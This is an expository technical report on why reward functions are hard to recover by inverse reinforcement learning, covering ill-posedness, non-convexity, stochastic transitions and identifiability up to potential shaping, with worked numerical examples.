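# Why rewards are hard to recover from behaviour: ill-posedness and non-convexity in inverse reinforcement learning with random transitions

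## Inferring rewards from behaviour: the problem and its two difficulties

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Roboticists, economists and researchers who study human and animal behaviour all have uses for IRL, but it is hard for two separate reasons, which people often confuse. The first is ill-posedness. Many different rewards explain the same behaviour, so the data may not single one out. The second is non-convexity. Some of the functions that researchers minimise to fit a reward have several local minima, so a method that only moves downhill can stop at the wrong one. Whether the agent's surroundings respond to its actions predictably or at random also matters, especially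 for non-convexity.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. Rewards arrive over time, so the model also needs either a horizon (the process ends after T steps) or a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

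A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, and its action value is the same total when the agent takes a particular action first and follows the policy afterwards:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + γ² r(s₃, a₃) + … | s₁ = s ]

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vπ(s′)

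Under deterministic dynamics, each action in each state has exactly one possible result. For example, someone crossing a street grid who turns right always arrives at the same next corner. Under stochastic dynamics, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, as when a shopkeeper orders one item without knowing how many customers will come.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives a numerical example of the shopkeeper's problem. The shop holds at most two items. In each of three periods, demand is zero, one or two items, with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The shopkeeper pays one unit per item ordered, plus the square of the difference between stock and demand. Working backwards from the last period shows that the optimal policy is to order one item when the shelf is empty and nothing otherwise. This is the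 forward problem; in the inverse problem, an observer sees only the orders and tries to infer the costs behind them.

### The inverse problem and why anyone wants the reward

In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) trace the problem of inferring objectives from behaviour to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control and to Stuart Russell, who posed it as inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Andrew Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem precisely in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as finding a reward function that the observed behaviour optimises, given an MDP without its reward and behaviour that is optimal in it. They used linear inequalities to describe the full set of such rewards for a given policy, then treated the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.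 The observed agent is called the expert, regardless of its skill.

A policy is enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment, and behavioural cloning fits one directly to state-action pairs without inferring a reward. The usual argument for inferring the reward is that it transfers to other environments. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report Russell's version of this argument, which is that a small change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies.

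Suppose demand at the shop falls, so that the probabilities of zero, one and two customers become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With an empty shelf in the last period, the average cost is then 0.6 for ordering nothing and 1.8 for ordering one item. A program that had learned the costs could solve the problem again and stop ordering, while one that had copied the old policy would continue.

Economists care about transfer for the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been high and has varied little, so there is hardly any record of how Danes behave under a lower one. Researchers estimated what car owners want and then computed what they would do under other taxes. Engineers also fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the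 recommendations built on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself, with no machine to train afterwards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions health economists who observe physicians' treatment choices to learn how the physicians weigh risk against benefit. For this purpose, and for transfer, a reward that only reproduces the recorded behaviour may not be good enough, because the reward has to be correct or wrong only in harmless ways.

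### The soft-optimal policy

Real experts are hard to model as strictly optimal. An optimal policy generally picks a single action in each state, so the model assigns zero probability to any record in which the expert departs from that policy even once. Rawat and Rust describe this as statistical degeneracy, since people in the same observed state make different choices and a strictly optimal policy cannot account for them.

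Most modern work therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy. The expert maximises expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, β times the entropy of its choice in each state, where entropy is H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s) and β > 0 sets the size of the bonus. Kang gives a short proof of what follows, for β = 1. Fix a state and let Q(s, a) be the action values there. The expert must choose probabilities that maximise their weighted average of Q plus β times their entropy. This objective is strictly concave, so it has one maximum. Setting its derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one, makes each probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). Substituting that back gives the value of the state. For a horizon of T steps without discounting, the result is three equations:

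πₜ(a | s) = exp( (Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s)) / β )

Vₜ(s) = β log Σₐ exp( Qₜ(s, a) / β )

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′)

The soft value V is zero after the last step and is calculated backwards from there. Its formula, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation to the maximum. V is at least as large as the largest action value and exceeds it by at most β times the logarithm of the number of actions. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy approaches the strictly optimal one, and as β grows, it approaches a uniform choice among actions.

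In the shop's last period, with an empty shelf, the expected costs of ordering zero, one and two items are 1.5, 1.3 and 3.1, so the action values are −1.5, −1.3 and −3.1. With β = 1, a soft-optimal shopkeeper orders nothing 41 percent of the time, one item 50 percent and two items 8 percent, and the soft value is −0.61. With β = 0.1, the shopkeeper orders one item, the best choice, 88 percent of the time. An action's probability increases exponentially with its value, and every action has a positive probability.

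Chance enters through the third equation. One period earlier, ordering one item from an empty shelf leaves one item over with probability 0.1 (soft value −0.15) and an empty shelf with probability 0.9 (soft value −0.61). The shopkeeper adds the probability-weighted average of these values, −0.57, to the immediate reward of −1.3. The log-sum-exp applies to the expert's choices and the average to chance, because the expert can favour actions with better outcomes but cannot influence demand. Several of the difficulties with random transitions arise from this distinction.

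Each reward yields exactly one soft-optimal policy. Kang shows that this also holds for infinite-horizon discounted problems, because each application of the recursion multiplies the distance between any two candidate solutions by at most the discount factor, so there can be only one solution.

### Ill-posed problems

In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a well-posed problem: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed. Reward inference can fail each of them, and each failure has different consequences.

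Existence fails when no reward fits best. Suppose the record holds fifty decisions made with an empty shelf and the order is one item every time. A soft-optimal policy always leaves some probability for the other orders, so widening the gap between the rewards always improves the fit a little. The best gap is infinite. A computer program will return some large number, but the number reflects when the program stopped and says little about the shopkeeper. (With a strictly optimal expert this particular failure cannot occur, for a disappointing reason: a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal and so explains anything.)

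Uniqueness fails when several rewards explain the data equally well, and nearly all the literature focuses on this problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two simple reasons it occurs with optimal experts. All behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, and rescaling a reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. The soft-optimal model removes some of this ambiguity. Under this model, a constant reward predicts a uniform choice in the last period, which can be inconsistent with the data, and rescaling the reward changes the policy unless β changes with it. But adding the same constant to every reward still leaves the policy unchanged. Over several periods, so does a wider family of changes called potential shaping, which shifts reward between successive states. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, possibly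 up to a stated family of changes like these.

Continuity fails when a slight change in the data makes the answer jump. For example, a program might treat the more frequent of two actions as optimal, then pick rewards between −1 and 1 that separate the actions as widely as possible. If the expert chooses the first action 51 times in 100, the program returns 1 and −1, but if the count is 49, it returns −1 and 1. Changing two decisions therefore reverses the expert's apparent preferences and any plan that relies on them. The soft-optimal model with β = 1 is much more stable here, since the estimated gap between the actions only moves from 0.04 to −0.04.

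### Convexity and gradient descent

To fit a reward, researchers usually write it in terms of adjustable parameters θ, define a loss L(θ) that is low when the reward explains the data well, and minimise that loss. Gradient descent repeatedly steps downhill, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient, or vector of slopes, and α is the step size. How much one can trust the result depends on the shape of the loss.

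A local minimum is a point with no lower point nearby. A stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero. It may be the best fit, a local minimum with a worse fit, a local maximum or a level stretch on a slope. Gradient descent takes a step of length zero at all of these, so the fact that it has stopped does not show that it has found the best fit.

A function is convex if it never rises above the straight line segment between any two points on its graph. Every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum. If a minimum θ* exists and the step size α is small enough relative to how fast the gradient changes, the loss after k steps of gradient descent exceeds its minimum by at most ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / (2αk), where θ₀ is the starting point. This bound does not determine which minimum the method will reach if there are several.

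Quasi-convexity is weaker than convexity. It requires only that, between any two points, the function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. The function still has only one valley, but its sides can have flat spots. For example, x³ is quasi-convex on the interval from −1 to 1, with its lowest point at −1. Gradient descent from 0.5 with small steps approaches 0, where the slope is zero, and never gets past it.

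For a smooth loss with neither property, small steps still bring the gradient towards zero if the loss is bounded below. The method therefore finds a point close to stationary, but there is no general guarantee of how good that point is. Rawat and Rust note that random noise in the steps can help the method escape a poor local minimum, but that it does not remove the worst-case difficulty of non-convex optimisation, which grows rapidly with the number of parameters. Gradient methods often do well on non-convex losses in practice, but this is an empirical finding about particular problems, and each new problem needs its own evidence.

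### Why the two difficulties are separate

A loss can be ill-posed or non-convex without being both, but the field's vocabulary does not make this distinction clear. Arora and Doshi, for instance, call the optimisation itself "essentially ill-posed" and then explain the problem as ambiguity in the solution.

Take a single decision between two actions with rewards r₁ and r₂, let β = 1, and suppose the expert chooses the first action 75 times in 100. The average negative log-probability of these choices is

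L(r₁, r₂) = log( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) ) − 0.75 r₁ − 0.25 r₂

This loss is convex, but it is minimised at every point on the line where r₁ exceeds r₂ by log 3, or about 1.10. The data determine the difference between the two rewards but not their overall level. Gradient descent reaches a minimum from both (0, 0) and (10, 0), but it returns different rewards, about (0.55, −0.55) from the first and about (5.55, 4.45) from the second.

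Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their min-max loss is the highest entropy-regularised return attainable under a candidate reward, minus the return of the demonstrations under that reward. The loss is convex, and two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ along a direction in which the loss has no curvature. These directions are the same at every point on the loss.

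For the opposite case, let x be a single reward weight and suppose the loss is (x² − 1)² + 0.3x. The loss has a single global minimum of about −0.31, near x = −1.04, so the best weight is unambiguous. But it also has a local minimum near x = 0.96, and gradient descent with small steps from x = 0.5 settles there, at a loss of about 0.29. More data of the same kind would not help if it left the shape of the loss unchanged.

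The two difficulties also need different remedies. When many rewards fit equally well, a small penalty on large rewards selects one of them, but this choice is a convention and carries no information about the expert. Restarting the optimisation from many points helps with local minima. It cannot settle which of several equally good rewards is the expert's, but it can help diagnose why runs end with different rewards. If their losses also differ, at least one run has stopped short of the best fit. If their losses and policies both match, the data probably cannot distinguish the rewards.

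IRL with random transitions shows that the two difficulties are separate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the min-max loss with the likelihood loss, which is the negative log-probability of the expert's recorded actions under the soft-optimal policy. With unlimited data, the two losses agree up to the constant factor β, so they leave the same rewards undetermined. With finite data, they still agree if the dynamics are deterministic. If the dynamics are stochastic, they differ, and the min-max loss remains convex while the likelihood loss in general does not.

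This report covers eight formulations of reward fitting, from Ng and Russell's strictly optimal expert to noisy physical systems. For each, it describes what the data determine about the reward, whether the objective is convex, what random transitions change, and what this means for someone fitting the reward by gradient descent.

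## An optimal expert: the linear inequalities of Ng and Russell

The simplest of the eight formulations assumes that the expert is strictly optimal. In the basic case of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the observer knows the transition probabilities and the expert's whole policy, including its action in states it seldom visits, and lacks only the reward. The rewards that explain the policy are then exactly the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, so searching among them is a convex problem, with or without random transitions. The difficulty is that many rewards satisfy the inequalities.

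### The condition for optimality

Suppose there are m states and k actions, and the reward depends only on the state, so that r is a list of m numbers. The policy is deterministic. To keep the notation short, relabel the actions in each state so that the expert's choice always has the same name. Write P_expert for the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's choice, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state, and Pₐ for the same matrix under another action a. The value of following the expert satisfies

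v = r + γ P_expert v, so v = (I − γ P_expert)⁻¹ r

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one state when starting from another, with later visits counting for less, so each value in v is the sum of the states' rewards weighted by these visit counts.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the rest in a few lines. The expert is optimal if and only if it cannot gain in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. The agent collects r(s) in state s whatever it does there, so only the expected value of the next state matters, and P_expert v must be at least Pₐ v in every row. Substituting for v gives

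(P_expert − Pₐ)(I − γ P_expert)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a

which amounts to m(k − 1) inequalities in the m unknown rewards.

If two rewards satisfy these inequalities, so does any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. Every constant reward, including zero, is a solution because it makes every action optimal. Adding a constant to any solution gives another solution, so the policy determines neither the scale of the reward nor its level. When rewards can also depend on the action, potential shaping adds more solutions.

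### A two-state example

Take two states, A and B. The action "move" takes the agent to the other state with probability p and otherwise leaves it where it is, while "stay" always works. The expert moves when it is in A and stays when it is in B. Subtracting the value equation for A from the one for B gives

v(B) − v(A) = (r(B) − r(A)) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

Moving from A raises the chance of being in B next by p, so the gap in expected next-state value between moving and staying is

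p (r(B) − r(A)) / (1 − γ(1 − p))

In B, the advantage of staying over moving has the same formula. The multiplier of r(B) − r(A) is positive for every p above 0, so all the inequalities reduce to r(B) ≥ r(A). The observer learns that the expert likes B at least as much as A, but not how much more.

With γ = 0.9 and a reward difference of 1, the gap is 1.00 for p = 1, 0.91 for p = 0.5 and 0.53 for p = 0.1. The expert's choice matters less when moves are less reliable, but the gap shrinks more slowly than p because an agent outside B takes longer to get there, which makes already being in B a larger advantage.

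Randomness does not change the set of compatible rewards in this example, but it can in larger problems. Suppose a walker avoids a short path along a cliff. If nobody ever slips, the walker must dislike the path itself or enjoy something about the detour, but if walkers sometimes slip, a dislike of falling is enough to explain the choice.

### Choosing one reward by linear programming

To pick a reward from the cone, Ng and Russell add two preferences. The reward should separate the expert's actions from the alternatives by as large a margin as possible, and it should be small, preferably zero in most states. In the version that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the program is

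maximise Σₛ minₐ [(P_expert − Pₐ)v]ₛ − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to −r_max ≤ r(s) ≤ r_max

For each state, the minimum is the lead of the expert's action over the next-best action, and the program adds up these leads. The second sum is the L1 penalty, which tends to set many rewards to exactly zero. The researcher chooses its weight λ. The bound r_max stops the rewards from growing without limit.

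This problem is convex for any transition probabilities. The values v are linear in r, so each lead is too. The smallest of several linear functions is concave, a sum of concave functions is concave, and subtracting the penalty keeps it concave. Maximising a concave function is the same as minimising a convex one. Random transitions change the numbers in the matrices, but those numbers are fixed before the fitting starts. The expert's policy is also an input, so the program never has to compute how the expert would behave under a candidate reward, a step that makes some later formulations non-convex.

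The min-max loss is convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Zhu and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they list only some maximum-margin methods as convex alternatives and describe most other formulations as non-convex.

With one auxiliary variable per state, the problem becomes a linear program with an L1 penalty and 2mk inequalities. Standard software solves it to a global optimum from any starting point. Gradient descent suits this problem less well because the objective has kinks where the next-best action changes. A subgradient method, which uses any valid slope at a kink, still approaches the best value if its steps shrink suitably and it projects back onto the feasible set after each one.

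Zhu and colleagues prove that the zero reward is always optimal when the penalty weight λ exceeds a threshold. They suggest using bisection to find a λ just below this threshold, which yields a very sparse but nonzero reward.

A full policy is rarely available in practice. When there are only recorded trajectories, Ng and Russell write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as a car's average speed, and fit the weights in rounds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the procedure, which starts with random weights and a random policy. In each round, the program estimates the value of the expert's policy and of every policy generated so far, solves a linear program for the weights that give the expert's policy the largest advantage over the others, then finds an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the set. A policy's value is the weighted sum of its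 feature expectations, the expected totals of each feature along a trajectory. The value is therefore linear in the weights, so fitting them remains a convex problem in each round.

Random transitions cause trouble in this version because the averages now depend on chance. In the two-state example with p = 0.5, let the reward be 1 in B and 0 in A. An expert starting in A gets a discounted total of 9.0 if its first move succeeds and 5.9 if its first success comes on the fifth move, while the expected total is 8.2. With few trajectories, the expert can therefore look better or worse than it is. More trajectories correct this error but don't make the cone smaller.

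### Why the choice is a convention

In the two-state example with r_max = 1 and λ = 1.5, the linear program returns −1 for A and 1 for B when p = 1 or p = 0.5, but zero for both when p = 0.1, even though the expert's behaviour is the same in all three cases. The threshold for λ is twice the gap computed earlier, because the same gap counts once in each state. At p = 0.1 this threshold is only 1.05, which is below λ = 1.5.

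When the answer is not zero, its size depends on r_max, which Zhu and colleagues say users can set to "their favorite positive number". They also let users who believe that rewards are never negative replace the lower bound of −r_max with zero. The same program then returns 0 for A and 1 for B. The two answers rank policies the same way in the original environment, but they can rank them differently elsewhere. Suppose someone blocks the way to B and adds an exit that ends the process with no further reward. An agent in A should take the exit if the reward for A is −1, but has no reason to if it is 0.

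Another reasonable rule gives different numbers again. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, presents a quadratic program that requires a fixed lead of one unit for the expert's action and minimises the squared size of the reward weights. Slack variables let an action miss the required lead with a penalty, which allows for imperfect experts. The program is convex, and the squared size of the weights is strictly convex, so it selects a unique set of weights. With a large penalty on slack and one weight per state, it gives the rewards in the last column below.

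| Chance that a move succeeds | Gap in next-state value for a reward difference of 1 | Rewards of A and B, linear program with λ = 1.5 | Rewards of A and B, quadratic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −1 and 1 | −0.56 and 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | −1 and 1 | −0.61 and 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 and 0 | −1.06 and 1.06 |

As moves become less reliable, the linear program's solution eventually shows no preference for B, while the quadratic program's solution shows one almost twice as strong as before. Each solution is correct for its own program, but neither measures how much the expert prefers B. The quadratic program requires a lead of one unit, which takes larger rewards when each attempt achieves less. In the linear program, the smaller lead no longer outweighs the penalty.

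Ng and Russell call their criteria heuristics, and The Gradient notes that they allowed for others. A sparse reward is a sensible guess when the task is to reach a single goal, but a poor one for a driver who constantly weighs comfort, speed and fuel. The guess has to come from knowledge of the task, since the policy provides no way to test it.

This may not matter much for imitation. Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

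### Tests on grids, and demonstrations that conflict

Zhu and colleagues wrote their software for psychology and neuroscience, where reward estimates must be reproducible because later analyses and experiments depend on them. They tested the linear program on a 16 by 16 grid. The agent can move left, right, up or down or stay put, and every action has a 10 percent chance of producing a random move. They supplied the optimal policy for all 256 states and set λ to 2 and r_max to 100. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, and its optimal policy matched the true policy in 94 percent of states. The calculation took 1.65 seconds on a desktop processor. Zhu and colleagues say that other methods generally take minutes on grids of this size, but they did not run a direct comparison.

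The similarity score should be read with caution. Cosine similarity is 1 for two rewards that differ only in scale, but it changes when a constant is added to every state's reward, and the policy cannot determine that constant. Zhu and colleagues expect a random reward to score around 0, which is right for rewards centred on zero, but two unrelated rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75. The constraints force the expert's policy to be optimal under the recovered reward, so the mismatch in 6 percent of states must come from ties between equally good actions or from rounding in the solver. Ties are to be expected because the program permits a lead of zero.

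The method fails when the expert's goal changes during the recording. Suppose an animal goes from A to B for food and later from B to A for water. The first trip requires r(B) ≥ r(A) and the second requires r(A) ≥ r(B). Only constant rewards satisfy both, and the L1 penalty then selects the zero reward. Zhu and colleagues warn that conflicting demonstrations in general are likely to produce this result, which is useless to the researcher.

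Their remedy is to cut the record into segments with one goal each, and to require optimality only in the states visited during a segment. They tested it on a 48 by 48 grid, again with 10 percent random moves, where the expert seeks a single reward that reappears at a random place after each capture. The record had 2,022 actions and 48 changes of location. In every segment, the estimated reward was highest in the correct state, and the predicted actions matched 94 percent of those recorded. Processing all the segments took 432 milliseconds. However, Zhu and colleagues told the program when the reward moved, and someone studying a real animal would have to estimate those times first. Restricting the transition matrices to visited states also discards the probability of moving to any other state. The software rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, which introduces another error.

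### How Hadamard's conditions fail

The zero reward always solves the inequalities, but researchers want a reward under which the expert's actions are better than the alternatives, and such a reward may not exist, as with the animal that wants both food and water. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, review the same issue for decision problems in general. When noise or inconsistent behaviour means that no parameters make every observed decision optimal, researchers replace this requirement with a loss that measures how far the decisions fall short. Dong's slack variables serve this purpose. The margin program can also fail to have a solution if the bound r_max is removed. Doubling a reward then doubles both its margin and its penalty, so if the total is positive for some reward, it has no maximum.

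The reward in the two-state example is not unique, because a half-plane of rewards is compatible with the expert's policy. One response is to add a condition that excludes the trivial rewards. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) does this with a linear normalisation constraint, in a setting with infinitely many inequalities. Another response is to look for the set of all compatible rewards. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work that takes this approach. A policy in a known environment has exactly one such set, so the remaining task is to estimate it accurately from a finite record.

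Continuity fails when the observer has to work from estimates, because a small change in an estimate can make the recovered reward jump. In the earlier linear program with λ = 1.5, the observer might estimate p by watching 100 attempts to move. With 24 successes, the threshold for λ is 1.52 and the program returns −1 and 1. With 23 successes, the threshold is 1.498 and the program returns 0 and 0. One fewer success removes the expert's apparent preference, even though the problem is convex and the software has solved it exactly.

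### Several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of compatible rewards and give up the assumption of an optimal expert. They observe several demonstrators and attach to each a number ε, an upper bound on how much return that demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward is compatible with a demonstrator if

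(highest attainable return under r) − (demonstrator's return under r) ≤ ε

and the feasible reward set contains the rewards that are compatible with every demonstrator. The return here is an average over discounted time, so it is the sum of r(s, a) multiplied by the share of that time the demonstrator spends on each state-action pair. For a fixed policy it is linear in r. The highest attainable return is a maximum of such functions and therefore convex. The feasible set is thus convex under random transitions too, and linear programming can search it.

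Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of feasible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. Even a demonstrator who performs badly can shrink it, because the bound on their loss can rule out rewards. Suppose a reward is 1 for every state-action pair seen so far and 0 for all others. Every existing demonstrator is optimal under it. A new demonstrator who spends 30 percent of the time on unseen pairs loses 0.3 under this reward. If the declared bound on their loss is below 0.3, the reward is no longer feasible. Kim and colleagues turn this argument into a sufficient condition for the set to shrink strictly.

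They also prove two guarantees about how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. They measure the mismatch by the most the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward still in the set. The first guarantee bounds this loss by the distance between the optimal behaviour and some weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the same weighted average of their declared bounds. The second doesn't need a demonstrator near the optimum, but every badly wrong reward must violate at least one demonstrator's constraint. This works only if the declared bounds are nearly exact.

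Ng and Russell's difficulty remains even when the mismatch is zero. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which excludes the zero reward, but the constant reward remains feasible whatever the data. To choose a useful reward, they too maximise a margin, in this case the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they assume to be much worse.

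Their first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. Each demonstrator knew some of the portals, ignored the rest, and contributed 100 trajectories of 40 steps. The comparison method was a maximum-entropy model, which fits a single reward to the pooled data. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002, while the maximum-entropy model's loss fell from 0.594 to 0.330. In the harder series, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from the others'. The loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum-entropy model barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. All these losses are averages over 20 random maps. A constant reward would also have a loss of 0, so the results are informative only together with the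 rule that makes the reward separate the demonstrators from the baseline.

The second experiment avoids that weakness. Kim and colleagues fitted a model based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to arithmetic tasks that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool and made incorrect calls to the others. When optimal answers were compared with answers that contained at most one error, the fitted model gave the optimal answer the higher reward 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. The maximum-entropy model averaged 32 percent, below the 50 percent that a constant reward would score, because it rewarded the mistakes that most demonstrators shared.

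Neither experiment tests random transitions, because moving in the grid and adding a word to a text are both deterministic. The theory covers random transitions, but the neural-network version may not handle them as well. It penalises a violated inequality using the average value of the recorded next states. If each state-action pair occurs only once in the data, that average is a single draw, and a lucky transition looks like a violation. The network also makes the fitting problem non-convex in its parameters, and Kim and colleagues give no convergence guarantee.

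The method depends most on the declared bounds. Kim and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for every demonstrator in the grid. Where the true losses are unknown, they suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. Bounds that are too generous leave wrong rewards in the set, while bounds that are too tight can exclude the true reward. Solving the linear program does not reveal this exclusion, because the constant reward always satisfies every constraint and so the set is never empty.

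## A soft-optimal expert: what one environment leaves undetermined

A strictly optimal policy shows only which action is best in each state, so it gives the observer inequalities between action values. A soft-optimal policy also shows how much better one action is than another, which gives the observer equations. In the shop's last period, with an empty shelf and β = 1, the shopkeeper orders one item 50 percent of the time and nothing 41 percent of the time, so the two action values must differ by log(0.50/0.41), or about 0.2.

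These equations still leave one unknown number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly what is missing. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, β, γ and the expert's whole policy π, which is at least as much as unlimited data from one environment could supply. Every function V that assigns a number to each state then yields exactly one reward that explains the policy, and no other rewards explain it:

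r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a]

### The proof

Take any V and define r by this formula. Adding the discounted expected value of the next state to r cancels the last term, which leaves these action values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] = β log π(a | s) + V(s)

The soft value of a state is the log-sum-exp of its action values. The probabilities in π add up to one, so

β log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a) / β ) = V(s) + β log Σₐ π(a | s) = V(s)

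V therefore satisfies the soft-value recursion for the reward r. That recursion has only one solution when γ is below 1, so V is the soft value under r. The soft-optimal policy is exp((Q − V)/β), which equals π, so r explains π.

Conversely, if r is any reward that explains the policy and V is its soft value, then soft-optimality means β log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − V(s), and rearranging gives the formula. The family therefore contains every compatible reward. Two different functions V cannot give the same reward, because each reward has only one soft value.

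Counting unknowns gives the same result. With m states and k actions there are mk rewards, but the policy gives only m(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves m degrees of freedom in the rewards. Over a finite horizon, the formula holds in every period, with a separate V for each and a known payoff at the end.

The simplest choice is V = 0, which gives the reward β log π. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic. Every state has a soft value of zero under it, so the expert has no reason to look ahead. In the shop's last period, the myopic rewards for ordering zero, one and two items with an empty shelf are −0.89, −0.69 and −2.49. The real rewards are −1.5, −1.3 and −3.1, each 0.61 lower. With one item on the shelf, the real rewards are only 0.15 lower than the myopic ones. The myopic reward reproduces the orders but doesn't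 reflect that the shopkeeper is better off with an item in stock.

### Fitting the reward by gradient descent

Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They supplied the exact policy and fitted a reward R and a value function v together by minimising the sum, over all states and actions, of

( π(a | s) − exp( R(s, a) + γ E[v(s′) | s, a] − v(s) ) )²

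They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, from six random starting points. The loss fell close to zero and the fitted policy was close to the true one, but the fitted reward was wrong, even though there was no sampling and so no sampling error.

Local minima cannot explain it either. The loss is not convex, since each squared term curves downwards wherever the fitted probability is less than half the true one. But R(s, a) can vary independently for each state-action pair, and the slope with respect to it is zero only where the fitted probability equals the true one. Every stationary point is therefore a perfect fit, yet the reward that gradient descent returns still depends on where it started.

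Taking logarithms first makes the problem even simpler, because the equations become linear in R and v. Minimising their squared errors is then a convex problem for any transition probabilities. The set of compatible rewards is flat, meaning it contains the whole straight line through any two of its members.

### Potential shaping

Subtracting one compatible reward from another removes the policy term. What remains is a potential-shaping term,

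Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

where Φ is the difference between the two soft values. Two rewards have the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment if and only if they differ by a term of this kind. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to infinite sets of states and actions, and they add a second ambiguity when the observer sees only trajectories, because rewards can take any value in situations that never occur. They also describe shaping terms in another way. Taken as a reward on its own, a shaping term never makes one action better than another, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards.

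In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Cao and colleagues point out that, in a fixed environment, this change, called shaping, describes all the rewards that fit a soft-optimal expert's policy but only some of those that fit the policy of a strictly optimal agent, the kind Ng, Harada and Russell considered. They also note that their own result holds for a single set of transition probabilities, while the 1999 guarantee covers every environment.

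This second difference arises because γΦ(s′) depends on the state the agent reaches, so its average changes when the transition probabilities change. A reward of the form r(s, a) contains only the average under the old probabilities, and that number stays the same when the environment changes.

### A two-step example

Suppose an agent starts in state x and makes two choices, with β = 1 and no discounting. It first chooses "safe", which always leads to y, or "risky", which leads to y or z with probability one half each. In either state, it then picks one of two final actions, and the process ends. The zero reward is always 0. The shaped reward is 1 for choosing "risky", −2 for either final action in z, and 0 otherwise.

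Under the zero reward, y and z both have a soft value of log 2, so "safe" and "risky" are equally good and the agent chooses each half the time. Under the shaped reward, which comes from the potential Φ(z) = −2 with Φ = 0 in x and y, z is worth 2 less. "Risky" leads to z half the time, which lowers its expected value by 1, and the bonus of 1 exactly offsets this. The agent again chooses each action half the time, and its final choices are also evenly split, so no amount of data from this environment can distinguish the two rewards.

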